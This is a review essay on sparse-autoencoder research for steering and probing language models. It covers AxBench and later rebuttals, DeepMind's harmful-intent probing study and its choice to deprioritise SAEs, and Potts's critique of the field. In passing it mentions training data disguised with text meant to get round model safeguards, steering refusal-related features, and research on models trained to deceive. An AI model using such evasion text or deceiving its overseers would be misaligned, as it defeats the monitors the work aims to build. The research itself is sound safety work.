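The team's own attempt to use one of the agents' methods at a larger scale shows how hard it is to know when a method has been tried enough. They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and their best configuration improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The method depends on the untrained model's own preferences between two responses, and these were too weak to be useful. The team measured them only by making the model choose A or B in a single token. They didn't let the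 model reason first, and they suspect they failed to draw out what it knew. The result is a good reason not to deploy that version, but only weak evidence that the method can't work at that scale.

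## Sparse autoencoders for steering: a negative result and its partial reversal

Steering a model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires someone to pick a feature from a dictionary that may hold 16,000 or 131,000 of them, a choice most training methods don't involve. If the feature is wrong, tuning anything else won't help. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features steered language models much worse than simple alternatives did. Two later teams argued that the benchmark had used poorly chosen features or poor labels, and they got much higher scores with features they selected themselves. But neither team reran the trained alternatives under its own conditions.

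### From a feature to a changed answer

In May 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one SAE feature. David Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to do the same with the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. His attempt shows how many decisions this kind of steering involves.

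Louapre first needed to find a feature for the Eiffel Tower. Researchers train an SAE without specifying any concepts, so its features are numbered directions in the model's activations, with no names attached. The website Neuronpedia shows which texts activate each feature most and gives it a short label, often one that a language model wrote from those texts. Louapre found Eiffel Tower features in every layer the SAEs covered. He chose layer 15, about halfway through the network, because researchers believe middle layers represent more abstract concepts. He found one clear candidate there, feature 21576.

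A feature's label can be misleading because it describes the texts that activate the feature, which may differ from what the model writes when someone turns the feature up.

Louapre next had to choose the steering strength. When he asked "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model present itself as a large metal structure, while 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times a feature's highest recorded activation, which would be roughly 25 to 50 for this feature, but almost anything above 20 gave gibberish. He found that the best strength was about half the typical size of the activations at that layer, and that only a narrow range around it was usable.

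Finally, he had to decide how to change the activation. Let *x* be the model's activation, *d* the feature's direction, *z* how active the feature already is, and *α* the strength. One option is to add the direction:

*x* ← *x* + *αd*.

The other is to clamp the feature, which means holding its activity at *α*:

*x* ← *x* + (*α* − *z*)*d*.

Adding and clamping have the same effect while the feature is inactive. Once the model has written "Eiffel", the feature becomes active by itself, so adding pushes it higher while clamping keeps it at the same level. This may be why Louapre got better results from clamping. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on their models, so the better method may depend on the model.

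### What AxBench measured

Wu and colleagues tested steering at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. At each layer, they used 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's labels. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into its replies.

Another language model judged each reply on three questions. Does it include the concept? Does it respond to the instruction? Is it fluent? Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points. With *C*, *I* and *F* for the three scores, the overall score is their harmonic mean,

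3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*),

or zero if any of them is zero. An example from a later study shows how this works. Researchers turned up an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a total of 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. That earned 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so the total was zero.

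Wu and colleagues used ten instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They chose the strength on five instructions and reported the score on the other five. The average scores over the four places were:

| Method | How it works | Score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the activations | 0.741 |
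| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the model's weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that both detects the concept and steers towards it | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the feature whose label is the concept | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.157 |

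In *AxBench*, prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs at steering. DiffMean, which needs little more than subtraction, also scored higher than SAEs. SAEs did beat steering with the direction of a linear probe, which scored 0.098 on the leaderboard in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* repository.

The design both hurt and helped SAEs. If Neuronpedia labelled a feature "baseball" but turning it up made the model write about statistics, the SAE got a low score for that concept. The wrong label didn't affect prompting or LoRA, because they used the word "baseball" or example texts about baseball. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAE result. But every concept on the list came from the label of an SAE feature, so the SAE always had a feature that at least nominally matched. It might not have one for a concept chosen independently.

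Instead of relying on the labels, SAE-A picked the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. It scored slightly lower than the method that used the labels, so a feature that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it.

The trained baselines could probably have scored higher too. The team tuned the baselines' hyperparameters on ten concepts, using scores for detecting concepts rather than steering towards them. Newer methods on the leaderboard suggest how much trained steering could improve. RePS, which learns a single steering direction, averages 0.720, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1. HyperSteer has results at only two of the four places, where it averages 0.917 and prompting averages 0.903. So the low SAE score wasn't evidence that steering through activations must do worse than prompting.

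### Filtering features by what they make the model write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explained the low SAE scores by distinguishing two roles a feature can have. An input feature responds to certain words in the text the model reads. An output feature makes the model more likely to write certain words. In one of their examples, a feature in layer 8 responded strongly to "primary". Turning it up moderately had no useful effect, and turning it up further made the model write "school school school", as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 linked to "hair" worked much better. Turning it up to a suitable strength made the model continue a story with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

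To find output features, the team first multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into words. This gives the 20 words that the feature should promote most. They then gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turned the feature up strongly, and looked at the highest-ranked of the 20 words in the model's prediction. If that word has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* words, let

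*P* = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*.

The output score is *P* with the feature turned up minus *P* without it. The "hair" feature scored 0.808 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. Computing one score takes about six seconds on a single graphics card, so scoring a dictionary of 16,000 features would take a little over a day.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of both Gemma models. Features in the first half of the network were mostly input features, and output features appeared mainly in the last third. When the team kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the steered texts contained about twice as many of the promoted words. Dropping features at random made no significant difference. But this test is somewhat circular, because the output score already measures whether turning up the feature promotes those same words.

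The more independent test used AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

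Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But the scores had already risen before they filtered anything. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain over AxBench's figure came from the rerun. They suggest that their different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible. They had also switched the judge to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

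A change in how the scores were combined probably mattered too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each reply's three scores, then averages across replies. Arad and colleagues averaged each score over the five test replies, then took the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose one reply has the concept but ignores the instruction, another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, and both are perfectly fluent. AxBench's method gives both replies zero, so the average is zero. With the other method, the average scores are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2.

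Averaging each score across replies before taking the harmonic mean can never give a lower result than calculating it reply by reply, and the difference can be large. At his best strength, Louapre measured averages of about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is 1.0, but his score, calculated reply by reply, was about 0.45. The scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 in the table were not raised in this way, because Arad and colleagues copied them from AxBench.

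Filtering also removed concepts from the SAE average but not from LoRA's. If "baseball" had only a weak feature, for example, it no longer counted towards the SAE score, so the filtered SAEs weren't tested on many of the concepts they were likely to fail. The cut-off of 0.1 was the best of the four that the team reported. At layer 20, the score fell from 0.373 at a cut-off of 0.001 to 0.338 at 0.01, then rose to 0.546 at 0.1.

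The comparison between filtered and unfiltered SAEs is sounder, because both used the same judge and arithmetic. It is decent evidence that the output score can predict which features will steer well, but much weaker evidence that SAEs now match fine-tuning. Stanford NLP's leaderboard nevertheless lists the filtered SAEs at 0.508, alongside scores computed with the original judge and formula.

Wang, Hu and colleagues soon reported a better way to select features (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). They turned up each feature, measured how much the model's certainty about its next word changed, and selected the features with the largest change in either direction. They report steering scores 52.52% higher on average than with the output score. They also trained 90 SAEs on three models and checked whether the SAEs with the most understandable features steered best.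 On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was only about 0.30. It was about zero among the features their method selected, so an easily understood label is a poor guide to which feature to turn up.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed the labels as well as the features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people ask questions on subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports. Users tag their own posts, so someone asking about a pitcher might add "baseball". These tags gave Jørgensen and Hansen human-written labels to match with SAE features.

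For every post, they calculated the share of its tokens on which a feature was active. If the share was above a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They then compared these predictions with the real tags, using a variant of the F1 score:

2*TP* / (2*TP* + *w* × *FP* + *FN*).

*TP* is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicted the tag, *FP* the number where it predicted a tag the post didn't have, and *FN* the number where it missed one. The weight *w* corrects for how common the tag is, so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable. With Jørgensen and Hansen's setting, for a tag found on 1% of posts, a false prediction counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favors features that are rarely active outside the tagged subject.

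They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag matches for each forum. They tuned this procedure by hand on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B and seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums.

For each of the 50 matches, they clamped the feature at 20 different strengths, from 100 to 575, and had the model answer 20 instructions at each one. They chose the strength by four-fold cross-validation, using fifteen instructions for choosing and five for scoring, and repeated this ten times. The result therefore depends less on how the instructions happened to be split than AxBench's does, because AxBench split them only once, into two sets of five.

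SAE scores rose well above those in AxBench. With tags from several of the forums, they came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues reported, though prompting remained better. Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal. They think prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This concern matters if the goal is to learn whether a feature really represents baseball. But a developer who wants replies about baseball has no reason to discount prompting's advantage, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

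They tested two other possible explanations. AxBench had used SAEs with relatively many features active at once, because only those had labels on Neuronpedia, and Wang and colleagues had linked sparser SAEs to a closer match between interpretability and steering. In the new experiments, sparsity made little difference. The output score helped only modestly, even though it was the only step that checked how a feature affects the model's output. Most of the improvement came from matching features to tags.

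### Whether AxBench used one strength for everything

Jørgensen and Hansen give another reason for the low scores in AxBench. They say Wu and colleagues used the same steering strength for every feature, which would have been a serious flaw.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) show how much the right strength can vary between features. For each of 100 features related to refusing harmful requests, from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, they looked for the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. A strength of 2 was enough for 23 features, while 39 needed 3, 25 needed 5 and one needed 10. The remaining 12 didn't produce that increase at any strength up to 20. If a team had used a strength of 3 throughout, 38 features would have seemed not to work, though 26 of them needed only a higher strength.

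But Jørgensen and Hansen are wrong that AxBench made this mistake. AxBench selected the steering strength separately for every method and every concept (Section 5.2). Each concept had its own SAE feature, so each feature got its own strength. According to an appendix, the best strength varies from concept to concept.

A smaller difference remains in the tuning. AxBench chose among 14 strengths using five replies at each, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose among 20 using fifteen. A choice based on five replies, each scored 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, is noisy, and Louapre's curve was still very noisy with 50. This noise does the most harm to a method that works only in a narrow range of strengths, as SAE steering did in Louapre's tests. It doesn't affect prompting, which has no strength to choose.

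In the new paper, Jørgensen and Hansen checked how much this mattered by measuring how well 100 randomly chosen features steered with their Neuronpedia labels unchanged. The scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so more careful tuning of the steering strength can't account for most of the improvement. The result also shows that the new setup doesn't inflate SAE scores in general, whereas the rerun by Arad and colleagues apparently did.

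### Whether LoRA got the same chance

Jørgensen and Hansen reran two of AxBench's methods, SAEs and prompting, and took the scores for LoRA and the other methods from the original paper. They tested the SAEs on Stack Exchange tags at layers 17 and 32, whereas LoRA's score came from AxBench's 500 concepts at layers 20 and 31.

The new concepts were probably easier. Prompting scores also rose clearly when the concepts came from tags, and a better choice of SAE features can't explain that because prompting doesn't use them. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA would probably have gained from them too, and the SAEs would then no longer match it.

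The paper argues that the easier labels don't explain the whole SAE improvement. With Neuronpedia's labels, SAEs were far behind prompting at getting the concept into the reply, but most of that gap closed with the tags, so SAEs gained more than prompting did. This is reasonable evidence, though prompting may have had less room to improve because scores are capped at 2.

A second comparison is more convincing because the new labels can't explain its result. Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original Neuronpedia labels to the features their procedure had selected, and these features still steered better than randomly chosen ones, even when the team left out the output score. But part of the difference could come from subject matter, since the procedure selects features about popular forum topics, and a model may mention baseball more readily than whatever a random feature represents.

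The selection also favored SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a dictionary of 131,000 features and all the common tags on a forum, and kept the 50 pairs that matched best, which excluded any tag without a good feature. But LoRA's score includes every concept on AxBench's list, however badly LoRA did on it.

SAE-A also used labelled examples to find the feature that best detects a concept, but it had to find one for every concept on AxBench's list, and it scored no better than the automatic labels. SAE-A and the later method differ in other ways, such as how they measure a feature's activity, but the contrast suggests that much of the later success came from being able to leave concepts out.

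A fair test would train LoRA on the same tags, then tune and score it on the same 20 instructions. With 50 pairs from each of eleven forums, the test would cover at most 550 concepts per layer, close to the 500 that AxBench used in each of its four settings. Until someone runs this test, the claim that SAEs perform on par with LoRA rests on comparing an SAE score on selected concepts with a LoRA score on unselected ones. The narrower claim, that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen features can do, has much better support.

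The judge may also have scored some steered replies too harshly. In one case, Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "cavalry" feature and asked the model to reword "The chicken is ready to eat," and the model began writing about a horse. The judge gave zero for the concept, which made the overall score zero. One point for the concept would have raised the overall score to 1.0. Amplifying a feature often brings in related words, whereas a prompt tells the model to use the concept outright, so a strict judge could lower scores for SAEs more than for prompting. In a small trial with Danish students, however, Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favored particular methods.

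### The feature, the label or the SAE

A low steering score could mean that the feature has little influence on what the model writes, that it has influence but is mislabeled, or that the SAE has no suitable feature for the concept. AxBench's main score can't distinguish these cases, though each would need a different response.

The evidence that many features were at fault is fairly good. Arad and colleagues raised their own score at layer 20 from 0.293 to 0.546 by dropping features with little effect on the output. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, 12 of 100 features failed at every strength, although the team had already screened them for some effect on the output. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 failed. The failures at layer 36 may still be due to the strengths used, because those features did change how often the model refused when the team pushed them hard in the opposite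 direction.

The labels' contribution is harder to estimate. Prompting also improved with the Stack Exchange tags, so part of the benefit came from simpler concepts rather than from correcting wrong descriptions of features. To isolate the labels' effect, a team could keep the same features, write a new description of each based on what it makes the model write, and score each feature against the old and new descriptions.

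Turning up a single SAE feature may miss most of a concept, because SAEs often split one concept into several narrower features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with about a hundred features or more at once, and added features that point in similar directions to the top-ranked ones. On Llama-2-7B, their best SAE method succeeded in making text less toxic 85.3% of the time. Of the two methods they tested that don't use SAEs, one that steers along the direction of a linear probe succeeded 71.4% of the time, and one based on the difference between average activations, like DiffMean, succeeded 67.9% of the time. In AxBench, the difference method had beaten SAEs.

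That advantage disappeared on Gemma-2-2B in a test where the supplied text contradicted what the model had learned in training. The difference method scored 60.3% and the best SAE method 60.1%. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with prompting or LoRA. They point out that some partly random sets of features beat the top 100, but they tried 32 such sets, and the best of 32 would often win by luck. Combining features also doesn't always help much. Louapre gained little by turning up several Eiffel Tower features together instead of one.

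Jørgensen and Hansen report less success with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they couldn't steer well using a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope. The cause may have been the steering strengths rather than the SAEs. The only range their paper gives is 100 to 575, which suited Gemma. Louapre got gibberish from the same Llama model almost every time he used a strength above 20. SAEs can scale their features differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but if Jørgensen and Hansen kept the Gemma range, they may never have tried a strength that could work.

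A dictionary may also lack the concept, since nothing guarantees that an SAE learns every concept the model uses. None of these steering benchmarks tests for this properly, because AxBench took its concepts from the SAE's own labels and both later teams removed concepts whose features looked weak. Someone who wants to steer a model away from deception can't swap deception for a concept with a better feature. AxBench's low average is therefore a better estimate of the results they would get than the later scores are, though it may still be too optimistic.

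## Sparse autoencoders for probing: how one team decided to stop

A developer who wants to detect deception or harmful intent, but not steer the model, can train a probe on SAE features instead of raw activations. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that such probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They also announced that the team would stop prioritizing SAE research, after spending much of 2024 on it and releasing Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They published their reasons, including some that weaken their case, so outsiders can check how good the grounds for stopping were.

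### Why SAEs should already have been useful

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check whether an SAE's features are correct. In 2024 they mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilds the model's activations and how few features it needs to do so. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind retrospective from December 2025, calls the team's reliance on these measures a significant tactical error. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful.

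Smith and colleagues therefore started from the premise that if SAEs will eventually help people work out whether a model is deceiving them, they should make something new possible today. The team looked for a task that they could measure objectively, that mattered to people outside interpretability, and that seemed to suit SAEs. They would have counted it as a good sign if SAEs beat well-built baselines, or even came a close second while working in a clearly different way.

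The team settled on probes that have to work on data unlike their training data. A linear probe can draw on thousands of numbers in an activation, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in the training set. If all the harmful examples happen to be commands and some of the harmless ones are questions, the probe may partly learn to detect commands. A probe that can use only a few SAE features, such as one for violence and one for danger, should have less opportunity to do this. The team expected such probes to do no better than linear probes on familiar data but hoped they would do better on unfamiliar data.

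### Detecting harmful intent

The team trained the probes to detect when a user was asking for help with something harmful, regardless of whether the model would have refused. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful requests with text meant to get around a model's safeguards, and paired some harmful-looking text with innocent requests, such as a word count. This gave 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections, with disguises and innocent tasks that were not in the training data.

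The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Five features closed most of the gap, and with about 20, the SAE probes fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But on the unfamiliar data they did distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

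The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which removes the limit on the number of features. On familiar data, this probe scored within 0.002 of the one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar data it scored 0.048 lower. The SAE had evidently discarded information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, so the restriction to a few features can't explain the whole loss.

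### Extra work on the losing side

The disappointing scores made the team wonder whether it had trained its SAEs on the wrong text. The original SAEs were trained on general pretraining text, which included no replies written by the chat model, so they might have lacked features for chat-specific concepts such as harmful intent. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and, separately, fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

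The team then tried several variations. It reset some features to random values so that they could learn new concepts, began the fine-tuning from different versions of the SAE, and added the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training data. None of these made a clear difference, though Smith and colleagues suspect their setup was too noisy to reveal a small one. They also compared two ways of choosing the features and got similar results.

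The linear probe needed no such fixes, so the SAEs did worse despite receiving more tuning. This makes the result much harder to dismiss than one using off-the-shelf SAEs, though it still covers only one concept in one layer of one model.

The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect. When the team looked at which SAE features best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones, a feature for question marks ranked near the top, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The collections also differed in formatting, such as how often a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before training the final probes. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse on the unfamiliar data.

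So the linear probe won on data that SAEs had helped to clean. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, but think they could have found the same flaws without SAEs, given more time. To measure the benefit properly, one could give two people the same uncleaned data, let only one use SAEs, and compare their probes.

### The same question on 113 datasets

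*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs improve probes across a much wider range of concepts. Its 113 datasets covered tasks such as deciding whether a headline had made the front page, whether an athlete played basketball, and whether a sentence was grammatical. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both studies, so the results aren't fully independent.

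The study had five baselines, from logistic regression (the usual linear probe) to small neural networks, with ten hyperparameter settings for each. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. For each dataset, the team picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on held-out data. It did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two held-out scores is what a researcher would gain from adding SAE probes.

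With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team had expected little benefit there, so it also tried four harder conditions:

- as few as two training examples
- as few as 5% of examples in one of the two classes
- up to half of the training labels corrupted
- test data that differed from the training data, for example because the team had translated it

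SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of them, although the team had helped the SAEs a little by using test scores to decide which Gemma Scope SAEs to include. The team also compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement with newer designs, so an outdated design probably wasn't the reason for the failure.

One feature shows how an SAE probe can fail on unfamiliar data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English text with a score of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was misleading outside English.

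### How a favourable result shrank

Kantamneni and Engels were more hopeful at first. In a pilot on about 60 datasets, which grew out of a two-week project, SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They took this as a sign that SAE probes would be a useful addition to researchers' tools. But a method that beats the baselines a quarter of the time is useful only if people can tell beforehand when to use it. The later study tested this by using validation scores to choose between SAE probes and baselines, and the advantage disappeared.

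Something similar happened when Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain a favourable result from Anthropic. Most probes read the activation at the last token of a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic researchers instead used each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which the SAE probe performed better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

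However, the SAE probe could now use the whole prompt, while its rival still saw only the last token. Anthropic had given its baseline the same treatment by taking the highest value of each number in the activations. That suits SAE features, which are supposed to mean something individually, but a single number in a raw activation usually doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens matter. With *x*ₜ for the activation at token *t*, its score is

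Σₜ *a*ₜ(*x*ₜ · *v*), with *a*ₜ = exp(*x*ₜ · *q*) / Σₛ exp(*x*ₛ · *q*).

Training finds a direction *q*, which sets how much weight each token gets, and a direction *v*, which detects the concept. When this baseline was included and both SAEs and baselines could use either the last token or the whole prompt, SAEs did better on only 8.7% of the datasets.

The apparent advantages of SAEs for checking data also shrank. One SAE feature led the team to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. But ordinary logistic regression also identified the mislabeled sentences. On those sentences, the single SAE feature still matched the corrected labels considerably better than logistic regression, though the two were about equally accurate on the corrected dataset as a whole.

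Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAE probes might outperform the baselines with more work, but argue that the baselines should then get the same amount of work. Another team had already reported that modified SAE probes did better on safety-related data, but had compared them only with baselines that used a single token.

### What the team concluded and what it did not

Smith and colleagues describe their own probing result as disheartening but not enough to justify the change by itself. They also relied on other researchers' negative results in probing, unlearning and steering, including AxBench, and on known defects in SAEs, such as features that fail to respond to some examples of their concept. The few clear successes against baselines seemed niche or contrived to them.

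The team decided to stop most of its work on understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, and they speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They moved on to other problems, including how further training changes a model's internals and how models behave after researchers deliberately train them to deceive. The experiment also left the team impressed with the winning baseline, and Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

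In the distinction between deploying, funding and believing, the team's decision was about funding. They did not conclude that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They expected SAEs to still help investigate puzzling behavior in models, and said they might return to the research if they found an important, tractable direction or if others made real progress on the main defects.

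The team also didn't claim to know why the SAE probes had underperformed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't give a good sparse probe. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. Or it may have represented accidental patterns in the data as clearly as meaningful ones, so that making the probe sparse didn't favor the meaningful ones. The team guessed that several of these were true at once, and wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

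### Whether the test suited SAEs

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment hadn't tested the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations perfectly into concepts that people can understand, sparse probes might generalise no better than linear ones, because the labels in a dataset needn't correspond to a handful of the model's concepts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about SAEs. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a shorter account of the 113-dataset study, also doubted that an ideal SAE would do well in such a test.

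Ordinary sparse probes don't take advantage of the fact that people can understand the features. Marks would accept a test that does, in which people read the features' descriptions and remove the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three datasets, using a language model to rank the features by relevance. The gains were modest compared with how much performance the probes had lost on the unfamiliar data.

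Nanda replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap between SAEs and linear probes counts against SAEs whatever the cause. He would have been content if SAEs had come a close second. The two were mostly judging different claims. Marks's argument undermines the experiment as evidence that SAEs decompose activations badly, but it is much weaker as a reason for the team to have kept working on them.

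The premise that a technique with a future should be useful now is least convincing for plans that need a nearly complete result. Some researchers hoped to list every concept in a model and check that none was dangerous. If an SAE captured 90% of the concepts, the dangerous one could be among the remaining 10%, so the technique might look worthless for this purpose until it was almost finished. Anyone with this goal could reasonably discount a failure in 2025, though they would need some reason to expect the missing part to shrink. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that the error in SAE reconstructions showed no sign of going away.

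The premise is much more plausible for a tool that people expect to improve gradually. Marks accepts a version of it himself. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and approximate interpretability should be useful already. But the premise only requires SAEs to be useful for something, not necessarily for probing. Finding the question-mark flaw in the team's own data was arguably one such use.

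### Potts's criticism of the field

In 2026 Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create AxBench, argued that the field had taken up SAEs without good evidence and then dropped them too abruptly. Many people treated interpretability and SAEs as almost the same thing from May 2024, when Anthropic published its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, until DeepMind's announcement in March 2025. Potts had warned in August 2024 that the field was converging too early, because SAEs had no record of empirical success that would justify neglecting other methods. He points out that the Golden Gate work didn't compare SAEs with simple prompting.

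In Potts's account, most negative evaluations had little influence until prominent supporters of SAEs began to express doubts. Attitudes then changed suddenly, and people dismissed the whole approach on evidence that it was unsuited to certain tasks. He thinks the rational course was to spread research effort across several methods from the start. Potts works on a competing family of methods, so he has a stake in the argument.

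The first half of his criticism is hard to dispute. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature in early 2025, they found few cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. Each case rested on a single example, and the baselines varied in quality. They also knew of only two negative results. The DeepMind team has since said that in the six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on SAEs, it learned little about whether SAEs could explain any activation in understandable terms.

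Google DeepMind had already given the best reply to the second half of Potts's criticism in its December 2025 retrospective. It wrote that it had given SAEs lower priority "not because we thought the technique was useless", but because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. A team can rationally make that judgment quickly. Its researchers could spend the time on other work, and it could return to SAEs later with little extra work because the trained SAEs and the code remained available.

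This argument justifies one team's decision to stop better than it would justify the whole field stopping. When one group moves its staff, other groups can continue the work, but if dozens follow, nobody may be left to find out whether the defects are fixable. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga attributes much of the earlier enthusiasm to Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers he mentored. If that is right, the same small circle strongly influenced both the rise and the fall of interest in sparse autoencoders. The team had explicitly said that others should carry on, so readers who took a statement about priorities as a verdict on the technique bear most of the responsibility for any overreaction.

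### What people have used SAEs for since

The DeepMind team itself released a much larger set of SAEs in December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the set covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version. Training included a method that reduces one of the known defects, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one in some cases. The team said that fundamental SAE research was still a low priority and that it hoped the release would help others. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models produce complex behavior.

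Many of the newer uses involve concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this difference explains why results on SAEs seem to conflict. In AxBench and the probing studies, the researcher named a concept, such as basketball, and the SAE had to detect or produce it. Simple methods do this well because a researcher can write a prompt about basketball or collect examples of it. They help less when a researcher wants to find out which of thousands of possible concepts matters.

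One of their examples concerns news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and picked the features that best predicted how many readers a headline would engage. A language model then described those features in words, which gave hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older ways of finding topics, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Movva both led that work and co-wrote the position paper, but the work did include the kind of baselines that the Golden Gate demonstration lacked.

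An imperfect feature does less harm in this kind of work. Once a researcher has used the SAE to form the hypothesis that protests matter, they can label the headlines for protests directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A probe keeps relying on the feature, so if the feature misses half the protests, the probe misses them too.

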